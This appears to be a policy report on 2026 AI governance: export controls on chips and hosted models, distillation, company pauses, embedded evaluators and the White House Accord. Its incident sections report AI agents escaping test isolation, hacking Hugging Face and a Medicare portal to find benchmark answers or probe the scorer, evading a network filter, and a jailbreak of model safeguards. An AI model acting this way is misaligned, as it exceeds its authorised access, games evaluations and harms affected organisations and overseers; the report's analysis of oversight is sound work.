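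The incident channel creates a more immediate need for information from developers. An American official cannot explain to Beijing what a company's agents are doing unless the company has told the government, and in a crisis the official may have only hours. The state laws on frontier AI give developers days to report serious incidents in most cases, and the reports do not automatically go to the official who would contact Beijing. For the channel to work in LaRoche's example, the US government would have to get reports from its own developers much faster.

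## Statements on transferring AI capability

While the United States was arranging an AI dialogue with China in 2026, it was also trying to keep its best AI from reaching China. It used licences and orders that companies must obey, as well as nonbinding declarations with friendly governments. Both deal with the same technology, so their effects can be compared.

### Four channels of transfer

A country that wants advanced AI can buy chips and train its own models, or obtain the weights of someone else's model, which give it a working copy. It can also pay for hosted access, sending questions to a model on the developer's computers and receiving answers without seeing the weights. It can use those answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. For example, a laboratory might put a million programming problems to a stronger model and train its own model to reproduce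 the solutions.

American law covers chips most fully. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November extended these controls. It also formally abolished a Biden-era control on model weights, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

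| Channel | American export law in December 2026 | What depends on promises or company policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for many countries, for Chinese companies anywhere, and for data centres that rent them large amounts of computing power | Allies' promises to cooperate on enforcement |
| Model weights | No standing control that names them | Developers' promises to guard them |
| Hosted access | No general control, but one order in June 2026 covered two models | Developers' decisions about which customers to serve |
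| Distillation | No control aimed at it | Terms of service, government statements and cooperation between developers |

Terms of service are contracts, so a court could in principle enforce them, but an American developer would struggle to win damages from a laboratory in China.

### What the missile regime achieved

The closest precedent for a declaration on technology transfer is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 governments set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its 35 members accept common guidelines and a technical list of items to control, but it is not a treaty. The guidelines set a strong presumption that members will refuse to export any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members decide case by case whether to export less sensitive parts.

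Each government then writes the list into its own export law. An American manufacturer of rocket parts applies for a licence to the Commerce or State Department, not to the regime, and its managers can go to prison for exporting without one. Members also tell each other which sales they have refused, and consult before making a sale that another member has refused. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another.

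Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), a country-by-country study of missile programmes, found that export controls and American pressure helped to end or limit several, including Argentina's, but did not stop those of North Korea, Iran, India or Pakistan. Argentina had been developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq, using European technology. It gave up the project in the early 1990s, after suppliers had become harder to find. Export controls were not the only reason, because Argentina also had a new government that was short of money and wanted good relations with Washington.

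China is a test of whether domestic law makes the difference. China, which was not a member, promised in the early 1990s to observe the guidelines, but it published no export regulations for missile technology until 2002. The promise was weak without a law, and the United States repeatedly accused Chinese companies of helping Pakistan and Iran during those years. American officials still imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for missile-related sales after 2002. The law did not end the problem, presumably because China enforced it unevenly.

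A government can also reinterpret guidelines that aren't a treaty without breaking the law. The Trump administration tried and failed to persuade the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime to change its rules. In July 2020 it decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive, which made them easier to sell.

The missile regime therefore supports the claim that nonbinding texts work through domestic law, but only if officials can turn the text into specific licensing rules and then enforce them. It also helps if most suppliers belong to the regime.

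### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, refers to frontier models once, in a list of technologies on which governments encourage partnership. On controls, the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They do not say which items they will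 control or which buyers they will refuse. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the launch "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation".

In June 2026 the State Department added a separate declaration on AI policy, which nearly three dozen countries signed. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That commitment gave developers no reason to become more careful.

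The San Francisco Declaration, which ten of the participants signed on 15 November, is more precise about what they want to protect. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers goods, software and knowledge "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give those actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. This could include stolen model weights and perhaps distillation, but the text mentions neither. The signatories resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on security and resilience. They attached no list of items and set no deadline.

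On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the new chip rule. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). About 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide that much, at roughly 15,800 units each. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre has already installed, if it starts renting them to such customers.

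The rule added burdens for some of the countries that had just signed a text on protecting sensitive technology as aligned partners. American officials still considered licences necessary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, unless the customer is American-owned or otherwise qualifies as American. Holland & Knight listed a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for preapproved companies, and expected immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers without prior approval.

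The Pax Silica declaration can't have caused the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that came out the same day, although both may have come from the same plan. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and does not mention Pax Silica, a State Department project. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer changed its sales or security because of either Pax Silica text, and neither text contains a request to do so.

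### Chinese customers and distillation

In September 2025, three months before the first Pax Silica declaration, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. Previously, a Chinese company could avoid the country ban by using a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that such subsidiaries could use Claude to build competing models, including through distillation, and that Chinese law could force them to share data with the state. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would affect revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

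American chip rules already took into account where a company's parent was based, but no law applied this test to access to hosted models. Anthropic's restriction therefore went further than the law required, and the company gave up revenue that competitors could take. The restriction also partly served Anthropic's commercial interest, because distillation helps rivals copy its product.

The restriction was hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has an interest in tighter controls on Chinese competitors. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect distillation, tightened checks on some types of account and begun sharing technical evidence with other developers. In early April Bloomberg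 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

Later that month, the White House issued its own statement, in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that the government would share information with developers and explore ways to hold those entities accountable. The developers had already begun to cooperate, so the statement can't be why they started. Better intelligence from the government might still make their defences more effective.

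As with a common format for incident reports, the developers had little reason to cheat, because each loses if competitors can copy its models cheaply and gives up little by reporting a suspicious account to the others.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government treated hosted access very differently in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reported that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone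 that evening.

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the directive before a House committee in July. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and confirmed that there had been no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

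The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either was enough. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a user of Fable receives only answers, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that customers might distil the model from its answers. But the essay points out that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the department does not treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

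In a letter, four members of Congress from both parties also questioned whether the department had followed the required public notice process and whether other available models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although its legal basis was uncertain. Export violations can bring criminal penalties, so a company takes a large risk if it ignores an order while waiting for a court to rule. Anthropic publicly objected that the action was not transparent, fair or grounded in technical facts.

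Fast compliance doesn't show that the order made anyone safer. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

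A binding order therefore ended in a set of promises, and the government did not publish their detailed terms. Unlike the promises in most declarations, these are backed by a penalty, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them. Anthropic knew what this would involve, since its best models had just been offline for 18 days. The public can't check whether Anthropic is keeping its promises, but the Commerce Department can, at least in part.

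The order also affected OpenAI, which never received one but limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for reviewing models before release. After June, a developer that joined this process may have done so mainly to avoid an order.

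### Coordinating allies or advertising toughness

The best evidence that informal agreements can coordinate export controls comes from controls on chipmaking machines. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict sales of advanced machines to China. The three governments did not publish the deal, but Japan's new export rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September. Manufacturers in both countries then needed licences for sales they could previously make without them. Domestic law enforced the agreement, much as it does the missile guidelines.

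Pax Silica could lead to something similar. Its members include several countries with important chip industries, and some observers describe it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The San Francisco working groups could agree on a list of controlled items, a common definition of illicit distillation or a shared test of who owns a customer. Three weeks is too short to judge the groups, since China took about a decade to turn its missile promises into published regulations.

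On the less favourable reading, the declarations present a united front while the United States controls transfers alone. It needs its allies less for AI than it did for missiles, because American chip rules already apply to data centres abroad and most of the leading Western models come from American companies, which it can order directly. The June episode fits this reading well. Six months after promising to try to give trusted partners access, the United States cut off British, Japanese and Australian users along with everyone else. Governments signed the June declaration on AI policy while the order was still in force.

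The signatories may have been advertising openness to deals rather than toughness, however. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the partnership as more focused on deals than Biden's policies were and less committed to restricting access to frontier AI. A Gulf government may sign mainly to attract chips and investment, and Washington may welcome it for its money. Such a government has little reason to write strict export controls. The argument that signing helps members coordinate will become more convincing if they pass matching controls that cost their own companies sales, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023.

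## Joint pledges by AI companies and their staff

American developers began sharing evidence of distillation in 2026, which benefited each of them and required them to give up little. Pledges to test longer or build more slowly are harder to keep, because a company that keeps its word may lose customers to one that doesn't. AI companies and their employees made several such pledges in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also suspended parts of their work that year, and the order of events gives some indication of whether the pledges contributed.

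### What rivals can do together

Some safety work requires more than one company. A developer can't learn from a rival's accident unless the rival describes it, and a common test is useful only if several companies run it in the same way. Companies can also reassure each other that they will all bear the same burden. Suppose each developer gains 3 units from the accidents that an extra month of testing prevents. It loses 1 unit from the delay if its rivals wait too, but 8 if they release at once. Each developer is willing to wait if it expects the others to wait, and a joint pledge can create that expectation.

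The pledge is much weaker if a developer can gain by breaking it. If releasing a month before everyone else is worth 5 to a developer and waiting with them is worth only 2, the developer does better by breaking the pledge even when it trusts its rivals to wait. In that case, signing achieves little unless the companies can check on each other and punish a breach.

Competition law limits what AI companies can agree with each other. The Sherman Act, the main American statute on collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between rivals to fix prices or restrict output without considering its benefits. They are more lenient towards common technical standards and exchanges of information about threats, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise by several developers to delay their models looks more like a restriction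 of output.

Safety is a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A shared standard can also make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

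In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some forms of coordination on the speed of AI development are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company that stops work on its own doesn't have this problem, which may be one reason each pause in 2026 was a single company's decision.

### What two industry bodies have produced

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and charities and universities later joined. In 2020 the partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, which a separate organisation now runs. In 2023 the partnership published guidance on releasing large models and on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made with AI. The database is useful to researchers, but it relies heavily on press reports, so it misses incidents that companies keep secret.

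The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes. This is the judgment of one dissatisfied member, but Access Now had observed the companies from inside the Partnership.

Four developers launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research and has published technical papers on testing and safety frameworks. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Most of what they tell each other is confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether a warning from one company has changed what another did.

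Neither body makes its members pass a common test before releasing a model. Even Responsible Care, which did not reduce its members' pollution, required every chemical company in the association to adopt the same codes.

### The 2024 election accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. The number of signatories later rose to 27. The accord covered convincing fakes of candidates and officials, and false information about how to vote. The companies made eight commitments, which included assessing their models for this risk, trying to detect such content and telling the public what they were doing.

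In early 2025, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the companies' follow-through. It found that signatories had taken some relevant steps, but the accord had no standard reporting requirement or independent verification. Outsiders therefore had to rely on what each company chose to disclose and could not tell how fully the group had kept its promises.

Some of the conduct also follows policies that predate the accord. In January 2024, a month before the accord, OpenAI announced that its image generator would decline to depict real people, including candidates. It later reported that ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and the sitting president in the month before the American election. The refusals are evidence that OpenAI enforced its rule, which it would probably have done without the accord.

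Fewer deceptive fakes circulated in 2024 than many people had feared, which could mean that the companies' safeguards worked or that few people tried to mislead voters this way. The accord did not call for anyone to collect the data needed to tell these explanations apart.

### A breach that took weeks to report

Promises to share information about incidents are easier to test, because incidents have dates. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. That was between 10 and 40 days after the company learned of the breach, and more than two months after it happened.

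OpenAI had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to share information about risks with governments, and it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when members agreed to share information with each other. The White House promise set no deadline, so OpenAI could take weeks to share information without clearly breaking it. The company may have needed some of that time to find out what its agents had done. But Australian officials couldn't look for damage on their own systems until they knew about the breach.

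California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents might not have helped, because those reports go to California. A deadline also can't speed up a report of an incident that the developer hasn't noticed, and OpenAI did not notice this one for at least a month.

Other cases may have gone unreported for longer. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said a more famous breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and some of the incidents may be minor. But if a voluntary promise doesn't define an incident, the developer decides which of the 80 would have counted.

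### The Hugging Face breach

The more famous breach happened between 11 and 13 July at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with weakened safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents found an unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, reached a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test.

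In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, spent only six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

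### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 23 July Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. A week later it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

On 28 July, the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and because they addressed the letter to the government, employers could ignore it without breaking a promise.

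The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. And 267 people signed anonymously, which protected them from their employers but made their signatures less informative.

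On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks. The pause covered work intended for deployment, and a larger planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had both signed the staff letter, so the letter may have reflected or strengthened support for a pause inside the company. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face breach and with early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and either would have been enough reason to pause.

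In early September several researchers left Anthropic and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had signed the letter. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning was a far costlier signal than signing the letter. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) places Amodei's essay after these departures.

In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models enough for safety work to keep up. He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face breach. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian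 states.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too. Elon Musk also supported pacing, but expected companies to withhold new abilities from the public rather than slow their research.

Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to the discovery of other incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

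On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations | Break-ins during tests |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face breach and the abilities of its next model |
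| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | Agents evading controls and probing government sites |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own test results |
| 15 October | Anthropic announced that METR evaluators had started work | Amodei's promise and the White House accord |
| 16 November | OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators | Altman's promise and the White House accord |

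The pauses followed incidents or test results, while the new access for evaluators followed declarations. The declarations could still have contributed to the pauses, since a company that had just endorsed pacing would have been embarrassed to carry on as usual after another escape. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped work before any chief executive made a pledge in September. None of the pauses required a rival to stop too, and OpenAI resumed the August work on its own schedule.

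### Whether the evaluators arrived

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company follows its own safety practices, to report incidents, and to examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank doesn't choose them.

Anthropic had largely carried out the promise within five weeks. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted information.

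These terms were better for evaluators than Anthropic had first wanted. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. Anthropic disputed that this account described all of its discussions. If the account is right, evaluators could hold Anthropic to its public promise in the negotiations, although METR's reputation also gave it bargaining power.

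Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting firm, is harder to regard as independent. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs.

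OpenAI's four agreements give outsiders new access but fall short of what Altman promised.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
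| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

As thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check was the first task on Amodei's list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objected that the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which promised independent assessment but did not require that assessors get the same access as employees. OpenAI probably complied with the accord as written.

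Some of the terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

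Outside evaluation depends on employees being willing to talk, because an evaluator with excellent access to computer systems can still miss what staff would have told it. Shortly before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

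By December 2026, Anthropic had evaluators embedded roughly as promised, though only METR had full access. OpenAI had a set of pilots. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's short engagements belong nearer the bottom of that scale. Several of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators, which would gain business from the higher levels.

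It is less clear how much of this access resulted from the September promises, because METR's access was already growing. In an older statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had tried informal evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangements. By October 2025 it was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

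The promises therefore accelerated a trend that had begun at least a year earlier. At Anthropic, METR gained a permanent place inside the company and stronger rights to publish. Anthropic seems unlikely to have granted both that month without Amodei's essay. The additional change at OpenAI was smaller, and the accord or the Hugging Face investigation may have caused part of it.

### Preventing regulation or asking for it

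Some critics think companies make such pledges to discourage legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and opposed new restrictions. Parts of the industry have also campaigned against state laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described a 2025 push for federal law to override them, backed by well-funded political committees, including Meta's.

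The signatories answer that they asked for regulation. Amodei called on governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's promise, and the staff letter was a request to the US government. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself without human control, and pace frontier development. Amodei had already asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, so he didn't invent the request to excuse the pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, which is a more costly sign of support than an essay.

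The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Amodei really does want regulation because new companies couldn't afford to comply with it. This is a reasonable worry about any expensive rule, though a law that applied only to the largest developers would reduce it. Both accusations are also hard to believe about the same company. Anthropic's spending fits the second better, while Meta's fits the first.

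A developer can call for legislation in general and still oppose every bill that would block one of its releases. Schulman's comment on the staff letter suggests that even sincere supporters may hope to shape the rules first. Amodei's November proposals are specific enough for observers to check whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains them.

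## The White House Accord of September 2026

The US government already had two voluntary arrangements for testing AI models when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Several signatories were already letting outsiders test their models, so some of what they do under the accord would have happened without it.

### Government testing before the accord

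The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, runs the older arrangement. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

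The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards weakened or removed, which lets evaluators measure what a model could do if someone bypassed them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

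This is good evidence that developers submitted models without being legally required to. But the total combines tests before and after release, and CAISI did not break it down by company, so it doesn't rule out that a developer submitted one model and withheld the next.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing officials to design a second arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A group led by the National Security Agency wrote the terms, and the large developers agreed to them at the White House on 4 August. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the participants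 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

The government did not publish the terms, but some of them leaked. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not appear to be covered. Companies are supposed to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers therefore see roughly what customers will get, but a developer that learns of a problem this late may have to delay its launch to fix it. The company's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review, which would be a real sacrifice for a developer that uses its newest models to write code.

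The public can't tell which models developers have submitted under this framework. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The clearest known case came before the framework was finished, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved organisations for about two weeks at the government's request.

De Mooy accepted that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objected that a developer couldn't know whether the review would cover its model, how long it might last or how to challenge the result. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." That claim goes too far, because officials can pressure a company in private, and they had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But secrecy does remove audience costs, because customers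 won't punish a developer for skipping a review they never heard about.

### The four layers

The accord, by contrast, is public. Trump posted it online on the day he signed it, as a single page of text with a page of signatures. The six companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
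2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

Infosecurity Magazine noted that the clause on hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. The accord also commits the companies to these steps "regardless of whether this is required", according to the text in The Western Journal. This promise is much clearer than any that developers gave at Bletchley.

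Banks and listed companies already organise their controls in a similar way, so that managers aren't the only people judging whether their own precautions work. But according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for them to follow. It doesn't name the auditors or require anyone to publish their findings. It also contains no penalties and puts no government agency in charge.

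Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment. Under the accord, the board committee should ensure that the company fixes this. But the accord sets no deadline, and it doesn't specify whether the company must stop using the agents in the meantime or tell anyone about the problem. The company could take a year to fix it and still claim to be complying.

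### What the companies already had

The companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. All six signatories except xAI had promised internal and external testing in the White House commitments of 2023. The table shows what else each had in place, including METR's study of the AI agents that developers use internally.

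| Signatory | Published safety framework | CAISI testing agreement | Took part in METR's early 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | August 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | August 2024 | Yes |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | February 2025 | None announced by May 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | August 2025 | May 2026 | No |
| Nvidia | By December 2025 | None announced by May 2026 | No |

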